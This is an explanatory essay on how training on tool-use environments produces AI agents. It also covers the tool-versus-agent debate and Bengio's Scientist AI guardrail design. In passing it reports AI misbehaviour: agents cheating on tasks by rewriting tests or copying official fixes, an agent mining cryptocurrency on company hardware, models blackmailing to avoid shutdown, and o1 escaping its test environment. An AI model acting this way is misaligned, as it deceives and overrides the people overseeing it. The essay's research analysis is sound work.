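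Comparing V3.2 before and after RL isolates the effect of RL on artificial tasks, because nothing else changed. The comparison with V3.2-Exp is weaker. The models share an architecture and a general training procedure, but V3.2-Exp is a separate release from September 2025, and its RL also covered reasoning and human preferences. A matched control would start from the same imitation-trained model and get the same amount of RL on search and code. The ablation is therefore good evidence that RL on artificial tasks can teach something that transfers to new tools, but weaker evidence that RL on search and code tasks can't.

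The finished model's scores also depend on how people run it. Letting it reason before acting raised its score on MCP-Mark from 26.5 to 38.0. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the model scored 51.4 when its context window was left to fill up and 67.6, with the same weights, when the scaffold deleted the history of earlier tool calls as space ran short.

### Varied tools against more examples

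In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared variety with quantity more directly. They built their tasks in the opposite order from DeepSeek, calling real tools first and then writing a question that the results could answer. For each task, a program picked a topic, 15 to 50 tools, and a few sample questions to suggest a style. Claude Sonnet 4 then researched the topic with those tools and wrote a question and answer from what it found. In two further rounds, it gathered more evidence and made the question harder. One medical question identifies a diabetes drug by its official codes and asks, among other things, for the difference between its two tablet strengths.

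The full collection used 373 tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general purposes. A larger model attempted the tasks. The team kept the runs that reached the right answer, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to imitate them.

One training set in the comparison had 12,000 runs that drew on all 373 tools. The uniform sets had 12,000 to 48,000 runs of web research, using only a search tool and a browsing tool. The table gives success rates as percentages. The last row averages all ten of the team's test scores, including four not listed here.

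| Test | Before training | 12,000 uniform | 48,000 uniform | 12,000 varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research questions (GAIA) | 22.4 | 38.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Web search (xbench) | 24.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Financial analysis | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| Medical records | 38.4 | 22.9 | 29.7 | 47.6 |
| Software repair | 10.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Office and other applications (Toolathlon) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
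| Average of ten scores | 14.2 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 29.9 |

Training on the varied set worked as well as training on the uniform sets for web research, the only area the uniform sets covered, and much better for finance and medicine. Training on web research also made the model worse than before at medical records and software repair, so narrow agent training can evidently make a model a worse agent on other kinds of task. Two other specialised models built on Qwen3-8B show the same pattern. WebExplorer, an existing model for web research, scored 17.8 per cent on medical records, and a model the team trained on software tasks scored 14.2 per cent.

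Some of the advantage could come from relevance, since the varied set included financial and medical tools and the uniform sets did not. But relevance does not explain all of it. Chen and colleagues kept the number of runs at 12,000 and added one field at a time. Adding biology and academic tools to a set that already included medical tools raised the medical-records score from 43.6 to 47.6 and the finance score from 15.5 to 18.0.

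The sample questions may also have introduced bias. They came from 22 benchmarks, and the team also tested the models on three of these (GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam). This overlap probably has little effect on the main result, because the samples didn't include answers and the varied set scored only slightly higher than the largest uniform set on those three tests.

However, the comparison may understate the benefit of more runs, because every model trained for 300 steps. If each step used 64 runs, as in the team's main training, 300 steps would cover 19,200 runs, and a model given 48,000 would train on fewer than half of them. Longer training might have made better use of the larger set.

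New kinds of tools helped more than new combinations of familiar ones. With only financial tools, expanding the set from 12,000 to 48,000 runs gave the model many new combinations and raised its average from 21.9 to 27.0. With just 12,000 runs from all the fields, it averaged 29.9. Adding more of this varied data helped a little, raising the average to 31.8 with 48,000 runs.

The team also applied RL after imitation and concluded that RL amplifies the benefit of variety, but this conclusion is less convincing. RL added an average of 4.6 points to models trained on one field, 3.5 with two fields, about 4.5 with three and 5.6 with four. The number of RL tasks also rose with the number of fields, so the slightly larger gain with four fields may not be due to variety.

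### How the number of environments matters

*ToolVerse* and *EnvFactory* offer a simpler measure of variety, the number of environments. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn 422 lists of tools into working programs, each with a small database of invented records. To make long tasks, they mapped which tools need the output of others. For example, a model may have to look up an event before it knows where and when to book a hotel. The task generator adds a tool to the sequence only after the tools it depends on.

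The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RL on different numbers of these environments, then tested it on τ²-Bench and the multi-step part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model makes the right tool calls. The scores are percentages.

| Training environments | BFCL, multi-step | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 27.3 |
| 200 | 35.8 | 27.6 |
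| 300 | 36.0 | 32.1 |
| 422 | 37.5 | 32.4 |

On BFCL, the first 100 environments brought about 70 per cent of the total gain. On τ²-Bench, the first 200 brought no gain, and nearly all of the improvement came between 200 and 300, so no obvious threshold applies to both tests. The environments added in that step may have been unusually relevant to customer service, or the jump may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. Each environment also came with its own tasks, so adding environments increased the number of distinct tasks too.

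A change to the training method had a similar effect to adding environments. Standard RL gives one score to a whole run, even if the model did most of it correctly. Zhou and colleagues scored each turn of the conversation instead:

advantage of a turn = advantage from this turn + 0.5 × advantage from later turns

Later turns count only if the present turn was correct. With all 422 environments, this raised the BFCL score from 35.3 to 37.5, nearly as large a gain as increasing the number of environments from 100 to 422. The τ²-Bench score rose from 30.1 to 32.4.

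Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, used only 85 environments, which their agents modelled on real online services. They trained models on 50, 75 and 85 of them, and BFCL scores rose with each increase. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the team describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if every environment were equally useful.

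The number of training environments is a poor predictor of performance when the environments come from different developers. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 33.4 after training on 85 environments from their project, EnvFactory, and 32.7 after training on 191 from EnvScaler. After training on 526 from Agent World Model, it averaged 28.7, slightly below the original model's 29.2. The training methods also differed. For example, EnvFactory used imitation before RL, while Agent World Model used RL alone.

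Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a steadier benefit from more environments when they tested Agent World Model, the pipeline they describe in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The pipeline generates an idea for an application, such as an online shop, lists what users might want from it, and then writes the database, tools and checks. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 10, 100 and 526 of these environments. Training on 10 made the model much worse, probably because it overfitted to the quirks of those environments. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more.

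The pipeline produced 1,000 environments for about $57 per hundred. At that price, the number of environments is unlikely to be a bottleneck, though Ngo expected environments to become one. Their variety could still be limited, since they are all applications built around a database, and the team deliberately left out web browsing and tasks that mainly involve looking up information.

### Recorded runs in pretraining

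Developers usually add recorded agent runs in fine-tuning. Adding them earlier may help, because RL reinforces successful attempts, and a model that has already learned how agents typically proceed is more likely to produce some. When Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL alone, it scored 44.4 on multi-step BFCL, compared with 49.0 when imitation training came first. RL alone also lowered the model's score on τ²-Bench.

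*No Second Run* (2026) describes 801-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, whose developers prepared 134 billion tokens of agent data for pretraining. Most of it came from software projects. The developers collected about 260,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and agents turned 220,000 of them into tasks. Each task needed a working copy of the project, an instruction, and tests that failed on the old code but passed on the corrected code. Open-weight models then attempted the tasks using nine scaffolds, producing about two million runs. The developers kept 1.1 million of these, averaging 91,000 tokens each.

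The average run was too long for most of pretraining, when the model processed text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The developers would have had to cut it into more than 20 pieces, and the model could not have connected an early decision with its result. They used agent data in the later long-context training, when sequences grew to 32,768 and then 262,144 tokens. The 134 billion tokens of agent data equal about 1 per cent of the 11.8 trillion in pretraining, but they made up over 40 per cent of the long-context stages if the model processed all of them once there.

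Using recorded runs in pretraining also changes the training objective. RL typically trains a model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the results that tools returned. Ordinary text prediction trains it on every token, so it also learns to predict what a command will return. That could help it plan by foreseeing the effects of its actions.

Models can also learn bad habits from recorded runs. The models that generated this data sometimes cheated, for example by finding the official fix in the project's history, installing an already corrected version or rewriting the tests. A model trained to predict such runs would learn to cheat too. The developers used agents to search for this behaviour and flag suspicious runs, so that people could review them or the task could be rebuilt.

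After light fine-tuning without RL, 801-30B-A3B had the highest average score on four agent benchmarks, ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and other models that had gone through full post-training. This fits the idea that agent data in pretraining helps, but the models differ in all their training data, and the fine-tuning could account for much of the result. Isolating the effect of the agent data would require comparing 801-30B-A3B with an otherwise identical model trained on the same number of other long documents instead, then fine-tuned the same way.

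### Habits of acting or familiarity with tool formats

A model could improve on these tests because it has learned general habits, such as checking a result before going on, or something much narrower, such as how to write a tool call correctly. Agent World Model provides the best evidence that format matters. Its training ended a run and penalized the model as soon as it made a badly formed call. On BFCL, Wang and colleagues found that training raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from 53.6 to 80.3 on tasks that need few tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on tasks that need many.

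Even the gain on simple tasks may come mostly from how the test was set up. Wang's team required every model to reach its tools through two general functions, one that lists the tools and one that calls them. The untrained model scored about 60 on single-step BFCL tests with this set-up. When Xu and colleagues tested the same two models, the untrained one scored 84.3 on single-step tests and the trained one 84.8. The untrained model could evidently make simple calls already, and training had mainly taught it to make them through an unfamiliar interface. On τ²-Bench, training raised the score from 26.4 to 33.5 in Wang's tests but lowered it from 32.3 to 28.4 in Xu's.

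Familiar formats are a less plausible explanation for DIVE's results. Its medical-records test requires web requests instead of the function calls used in training, and the records change as the model acts on them. The model's score rose from 38.4 to 50.2 per cent after imitating all 48,000 varied runs, and to 57.3 per cent after RL. Medical knowledge in the training tasks may have helped, but the model must also have learned something about acting that does not depend on one way of calling tools.

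Unwanted behavior learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. Agent World Model's training consistently encouraged tool use and included no cases in which the right response was to refuse. Afterwards, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on tests of whether a model avoids inappropriate tool calls. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the finished model often checks its work repeatedly, producing runs so long that they exceed its input limit, which lowers its scores on unfamiliar tasks.

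Training therefore seems to teach both general habits and tool-call formats, and how much each contributes to the gains depends on the test. Gains on short tasks can come mostly from learning the format, while transfer to a different way of calling tools is better evidence of general habits. Experiments could separate the two more cleanly by changing only the call format in one test and only the task length in another.

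### Which traits of agency the benchmarks measure

Of Ngo's six traits, these benchmarks mainly test planning and flexibility. In τ²-Bench, for instance, a model has to find the customer's booking before changing it, and adapt when the customer adds a request. The tests also measure the capacity to act, but we can't tell from a high score how the model chose its actions. It may have compared several plans, or followed a routine it had practised on similar requests. A success rate can't replace examining the model's internal state, which is how researchers found look-ahead in Leela's chess network.

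Whether training encourages consequentialism depends on the reward. DeepSeek's trip checker accepts any plan that meets the conditions, so training favours whatever brings about the result. ToolVerse rewards a turn only if it includes the calls in a reference solution. A model could earn full marks there by learning which calls go with which request, and it would earn nothing for reaching the same result in another way. EnvFactory combines both kinds of reward:

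reward = α × match with reference calls + (1 − α) × match with the correct final state − penalty for length

In its tests on BFCL, an α of 0.5 worked best, and using either part alone gave worse results. So rewarding outcomes alone is not always the best way to train a capable agent, at least for models this small.

The benchmarks hardly test self-awareness or scale. Success rarely depends on whether the model understands that it is part of the world, and its actions usually affect only one booking or one database. The benchmarks also test coherence only in a limited way, because a user supplies the goal and the scaffold can keep track of much of the task. The best version of Agent World Model's 4-billion-weight agent acted on only its three most recent observations and the actions between them, with a limit of 20 turns. The Gemini agents that finished Minecraft pursued one goal for 27 hours,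 which is much better evidence that a system can persist. But they too were given their goal, and none of these tests measures whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody had set.

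## Tool AI and Scientist AI: proposals for capable systems that are not agents

Developers train models to act because agents are useful, but some researchers have proposed very capable systems that would never act. Such a system would answer questions, rank options or estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the results. If such systems are possible, an AI system can become general without becoming an agent. Critics expect agency to emerge because training produces it or because users build agents around the system.

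### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), objected that an organisation working on AI risk simply assumed that any general AI would be an agent. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a tool was the more natural default. The argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which scores several routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it. The difference between a tool and an agent then comes down to one step:

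step 1, for both: find the action A that would maximise P, given a fixed data set D

step 2, for a tool: show A, its likely results and the alternatives

step 2, for an agent: carry out A

A tool in this sense can plan extremely well. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, because most software already ran as a tool or easily could. IBM's Watson answered by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

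One objection was that a system might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could report which data would help and how to get it, and that people could stop reviewing a kind of request once it had proved safe. Another objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He thought this called for security measures, since someone that reckless would ignore any theory of how to make agents safe.

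The separation between calculating an action and executing it is clear in AlphaZero, whose search gives every move a probability before the program plays one. It is less clear in a language model, because nobody specified P, the quantity to maximise. Developers can stop the model from executing anything, but they can't look up what, if anything, it maximised when it chose its words.

### Yudkowsky's reply

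Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that this description of both steps leaves out most of the difficulty. No system can check every possible plan. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where the effect of a sequence of moves can be calculated exactly, researchers took about 30 years to establish that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some require 20. Their program still did not find the shortest solution to every position. A general planner would return whichever good plan its search happened to find, so the result would depend on the search as well as on P.

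Showing the plan is also hard. The full reason for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of continuations, and people may be unable to check that a DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer. Developers could have the system choose explanations that people understand, but then it is optimising something about its user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring reports by how good the outcome is could instead reward false reports that lead people to do the right thing.

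This objection applies to systems that choose what to report for its effect on the reader. Google Maps mostly doesn't do this, because a fixed program draws the route. A chatbot trained on people's ratings does to some extent, because training makes it more likely to give answers that people liked. The objection is therefore weak against Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps but fairly strong against many later language models.

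Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that consults them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, and one of the most valuable is the tool itself. The best plan it finds may therefore be for the owner to run it as an agent. The owner could decline, but would give up the plan the tool rated highest.

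### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured a large collection of AI services rather than a single artificial mind. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The collection could be completely general, because developing new services would itself be a service, but it would not need to pursue any goal as a whole. Earlier studies had usually imagined superintelligence as a rational agent maximising a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

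This is close to what Ngo called the task-based approach. Language models are evidence against part of that approach, because one model learned to translate, summarise and add by predicting text, so developers do not need a separate system for each service. They can still give a general model a bounded job and stop it when the job is done. The scaffold then sets the limits, and the model may be capable of much more than the job requires.

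### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools at learning as well as acting.

The argument about acting starts from the time that human approval takes:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the total time taken by the human)

If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by RL to take into account how its recommendations affect users later. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement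 in two years.

This part of the argument is convincing where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. But it mainly shows that people will want agents, and a system can be autonomous without being much of an agent in Ngo's sense. For example, a trading program may act thousands of times a second but have only a few permitted actions.

The argument about learning is more original. A system that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within one degree in a 1,000-degree range, and each experiment shows only whether a sample melted. It needs roughly 1,000 experiments if the temperatures are chosen at random, but only about 10 if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each result halves that range.

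Gwern finds similar choices at every level of a neural network: which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how large a step to take and what experiment to do next. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, first learned to predict human moves. Self-play then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it explored positions that never came up in the human games. A tool trained only on expert behaviour may fail badly in situations that experts avoid, because those situations are missing from its data.

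Most of these choices do not require the finished system to be an agent. In XLand, choosing the right training tasks mattered a great deal, but the training program selected them using a few fixed rules. A network can attend more closely to one part of an image without pursuing an outcome in the world. Developers could use nearly all of these techniques to train a system that only answers questions.

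Exploration doesn't reliably fill the gaps in a system's experience either. KataGo learned by self-play, but an opponent could still beat it by steering the game into positions it had rarely encountered.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only the best possible systems, and in practice, training a system to act can weaken its other abilities. SIMA 2, for example, became worse at maths and science when it learned to play games.

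Gwern's argument fits language models less well, because much of their generality came from predicting a fixed body of text. Olmo 3, for example, chose none of its pretraining text. People had already done the exploring and written down what they found. Choosing its own data probably helps a system more where no such record exists, as in robotics, or where the system has to go beyond what people know.

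### Whether training has to select for agency

None of this settles whether a highly intelligent system would become an agent if nobody trained it to be one. In 2020, Ngo held the view that training has to select for agency, which implies that such a system would not become an agent. He compared it to the human visual system, which does very sophisticated processing without pursuing goals of its own.

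Ngo supported this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Goals and desires evolved long before people did science, so a system that does research may be easier to build than one that wants things. People find it hard to imagine understanding without wanting because their ancestors survived by acting on what they understood. If research is easier to build than wanting, even RL might not produce all six of Ngo's traits when it rewards answering questions.

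The paradox is weak evidence about language models, because it grew out of attempts to build each skill separately. A language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people describe their plans and desires, so it might pick up goal-directed behaviour along with everything else.

Ngo gave two main arguments against his own position. General intelligence may require training in a rich, open-ended environment, where systems that plan over long periods do better. Competition would further favor planning, since an agent has to revise its plans when rivals interfere. But he thought the overall effect of interaction was hard to predict, because interaction among humans also led to altruism that isn't based on calculating consequences.

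The other argument is that if several kinds of training could produce general AI, developers would favour the ones that produce the most agentic systems for economic reasons. Even a question-answering system might be more useful if it aimed to help its users understand the world rather than just to answer each question accurately.

Ngo also distinguished having a goal from pursuing it by any means. If a system is rewarded for solving maths problems and never gets a chance to acquire more computers, its training does not determine whether it learns to solve problems by thinking or by whatever works. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be more certain of getting one, but most people never consider it. But goals can also grow in scope. Humans evolved in small groups, and some now try to influence events centuries ahead.

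### Asking a question-answerer what to do next

Even if training produces a pure tool, a short program may be enough to turn it into an agent:

1. Give the system a goal, a list of available actions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask which action would best advance the goal.
3. Carry out the answer.
4. Add the result to the record and ask again.

If the answers are perfect, this loop behaves like an extremely capable agent. No component needs a goal of its own, because the goal is text that the program inserts into each question. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that someone could turn their non-agentic design into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident.

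Errors in the answers build up over many steps. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, will complete a 50-step task about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 61 per cent. A small improvement in the answers can therefore make the loop much more likely to complete a long task.

Programmers tried this on a large scale soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold, had GPT-4 divide a user's goal into steps, gave it access to the web and to files, and fed the results back to the model. AutoGPT drew a great deal of attention but often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at copying themselves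 and acquiring resources on their own. Later that year, Kinniment and colleagues tested four simple language-model agents on twelve tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes more impressive behaviour. One OpenAI model devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and a later model, o1, broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. These episodes are consistent with the poor results of 2023, because producing one clever idea is much easier than completing a long series of adequate steps.

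GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject but was a poor agent, which fits Ngo's view that agency needs its own training. Models run in similar loops now do far better. Playtech reported that four coding agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in 2026. But newer models are also more capable in general, have been trained on agentic tasks and run in better scaffolds, so we can't tell which of these contributed most to the improvement.

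### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is a much more detailed design for a tool. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can affect the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and restrict the affordances to reporting probabilities. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next.

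The 2025 design has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less weight, unless it explains the data better. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda would take extra bits.

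An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

probability of an answer = Σ (weight of theory) × (probability of the answer under that theory)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90 per cent chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it none. Averaging the two predictions gives 45 per cent, which would make most people cautious. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the second would predict no serious harm. No computer could list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both calculations. The world model could also generate artificial examples for training the inference machine, which should reduce the real data it needs.

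### Training towards truth

A language model trained on many copies of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write this. Scientist AI would instead record that a particular person wrote it, and would treat the claim's truth and the writer's wish to reassure people as two possible reasons for writing it. Users could then ask how likely the claim is to be true, as well as what someone would say about it.

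*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualisation. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs enter the training data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a report that someone made a claim, with its source and date. A second network, the Explainer, suggests reasons why someone might have made each claim, and must always include the possibility that the claim is true. The new design keeps the text but represents it differently. The robot model π0.7 benefited from a similar change, because labels let it learn from clumsy folding without imitating it.

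The training objective also differs from the one in RL. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, developers must not reward or select a version of the system for the effects of its predictions in the world. If they used real outcomes to reward a system for predicting bank failures, it might learn that a confident warning makes customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail as predicted. Developers could not even choose between two saved versions by checking which had predicted better after release, but they could record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

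People could still use the system to control agents. Before an agent acts, a scaffold would compare two predictions:

excess risk = log-odds of harm if the agent acts − log-odds of harm if it does not

The log-odds of harm are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If acting carries a 1 per cent risk and not acting carries 0.1 per cent, acting raises the log-odds by about 2.3, and the scaffold blocks the action if this increase is above a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness.

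### How safe the predictor would be

The 2026 design comes with a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would let a serious harm past the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

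They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a plan. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the consequences of those errors. Both estimates rest on argument rather than measurement, so the bound is only as convincing as the arguments. The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

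One commenter on an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* liked the direction but thought the line between agents and non-agents was too sharp. The paper calls a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning. The commenter argued that a system trained only to grade moves would also play chess once someone made the moves it graded highest. The commenter also doubted that having a single correct answer leaves a system no freedom in what it answers, since several complete theories might fit the data and give different answers. People could not easily tell why a superhuman system favoured one theory over another.

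Another participant replied that agency lies on a spectrum that depends on the training signal. At the most agentic end is a system that acts many times a second and is rewarded for a company's share price over several years. RL for current language models is less extreme, with shorter runs and weaker links to the outside world. At the other end, a system is trained on direct evaluations of its outputs, regardless of what those outputs cause. Agents could still emerge there, but it seems less likely. A third commenter suggested that if less agentic training needs more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation might itself bring back some agency.

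The reply seems right that the training signal matters. The XLand agents are consistent with this, since they pursued goals after RL rewarded them for outcomes. But no experiment has compared equally capable systems from different points on the spectrum.

There is little evidence yet from working systems. In 2025 the methods for weighing theories had worked only with specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, and Bengio and colleagues said they had yet to be shown to scale. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no completed algorithm. It also assumes that factual explanations will usually prevail over imitation, which experiments still need to check. The 2025 plan's short-term step is to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which would start with whatever the model had already learned by imitating people.

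### Whether human text plants goals

The case for starting afresh depends partly on the claim that ordinary language models develop goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. *Goals Without Authors* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio's team develops Scientist AI, calls this implicit agency. People who write usually have goals, so a model that learns to predict their text also learns what pursuing a goal looks like. RL then strengthens the goal-directed behaviour. Explicit agency, by contrast, comes from a visible loop that keeps prompting the model until the task is done.

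LawZero cites an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an agent opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In a test by Anthropic, models from several companies resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. These cases are worrying, but they don't show what caused the behaviour, because the models had gone through both pretraining and later training. The scaffolds they ran inside may also have contributed, as may their instructions, since the Claude model stopped blackmailing when its instructions put ethical principles first.

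The claim is also ambiguous, because imitating agency is different from having it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, although it imitates people who are. Similarly, an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Implicit agency would be more than imitation only if the model kept pursuing the same goal when its role and instructions changed.

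### Predicting against acting

LawZero supports the second half of the claim, that RL strengthens agency, by citing *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024). *Predicting vs. Acting* compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with chat versions also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

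The chat models predicted text worse than their base models on all nine collections tested, including conversations with assistants. They remained worse even after the team fine-tuned both kinds of model on each collection, so the ability was not easy to restore. When the chat models continued their own text, however, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

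Chat models also repeated the same phrases across answers. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens (pieces of text) appeared in 60 of a chat model's 100 answers, almost twice as many as for the base model, even though the team had adjusted the sampling so that the answers were about equally varied overall. Several long phrases often appeared in the same order, like the headings of an outline. A simple model using the network's internal state could also predict the next few tokens more accurately for the chat model than for the base model.

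The team's explanation is that an agent must be able to predict its own future behaviour, whereas a good predictor of text has to stay uncertain whenever the text is uncertain. This is a reasonable account of why long answers need some kind of plan. But the experiments measured predictability, which is a poor test of whether a system has goals, since even a form letter is entirely predictable. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the chat models had usually been fine-tuned on example conversations before RLHF. That earlier step could matter, since when Huan and colleagues trained a model on maths, imitation changed its token probabilities far more than RL did.

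Predicting and acting can also help each other. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used RL to train a language model to predict how an environment, such as a computer's command line, would respond to an action. The model's accuracy on recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, and its performance as an agent improved too. In one task, a mail program kept rejecting messages. The trained model correctly predicted that changing one setting would not help, because the program checked the recipient's name before it reached that setting, so it changed the right one instead. Before the training, it had predicted the result wrongly.

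The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. An agent needs to predict what its own commands will do, not how a stranger's blog post continues. This poses a difficulty for Scientist AI, because a predictor that accurately forecasts the consequences of actions is a better guardrail but would also be a better component for building an agent.

### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

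Testing the first half of LawZero's claim requires changing the pretraining text while keeping the later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then described situations and asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

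Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI increased it. Further training to make the models good assistants narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

This is good evidence that pretraining text affects how a model answers questions about AI behaviour, and that later training does not completely remove this effect. It is weaker evidence about goals. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AI may choose the treacherous option because that is how such stories go, and the questions did not require it to carry out a plan. The experiments also varied how the text portrayed AI, whereas LawZero's claim concerns goal-seeking people, who appear in nearly all human writing. Removing that writing would leave very little to train on. A more practical test would put these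 models in a scaffold, give them long and unrelated tasks, and check whether those trained on text about misbehaving AI more often pursued something nobody had asked for.

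## How soon training would produce agents: forecasts and outcomes

People who expect training to turn language models into capable agents disagree about how soon this will happen, and much of that disagreement is about data. An agent may need to practice long projects before it can carry them out, and each attempt takes a long time to produce a result.

### Task length and the cost of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford to train an AI system that could transform the economy. In simplified form, Cotra's model multiplies three quantities:

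training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per learning signal × number of learning signals

A learning signal is feedback on whether a change to the weights helped. Text prediction provides this feedback with every token, but a system learning to run a company might get no feedback on a decision for months.

Suppose training gives one signal at the end of each episode. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so one-month episodes require 43,200 times as much experience per signal as one-minute episodes. A billion one-minute episodes add up to about 1,900 years of experience, and a billion one-month episodes to about 82 million years.

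That ratio is a little over 15 doublings. If the computation developers can afford doubled every year, they could afford month-long episodes about 15 years after minute-long ones. If it doubled every six months, the delay would be just under eight years.

Developers can shorten the wait by scoring intermediate steps, as ToolVerse did with each turn of a conversation. They can also train mainly on short tasks, if the skills carry over to long ones. In this model, when capable agents arrive depends heavily on whether those skills carry over.

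### AI 2027 and the bear case

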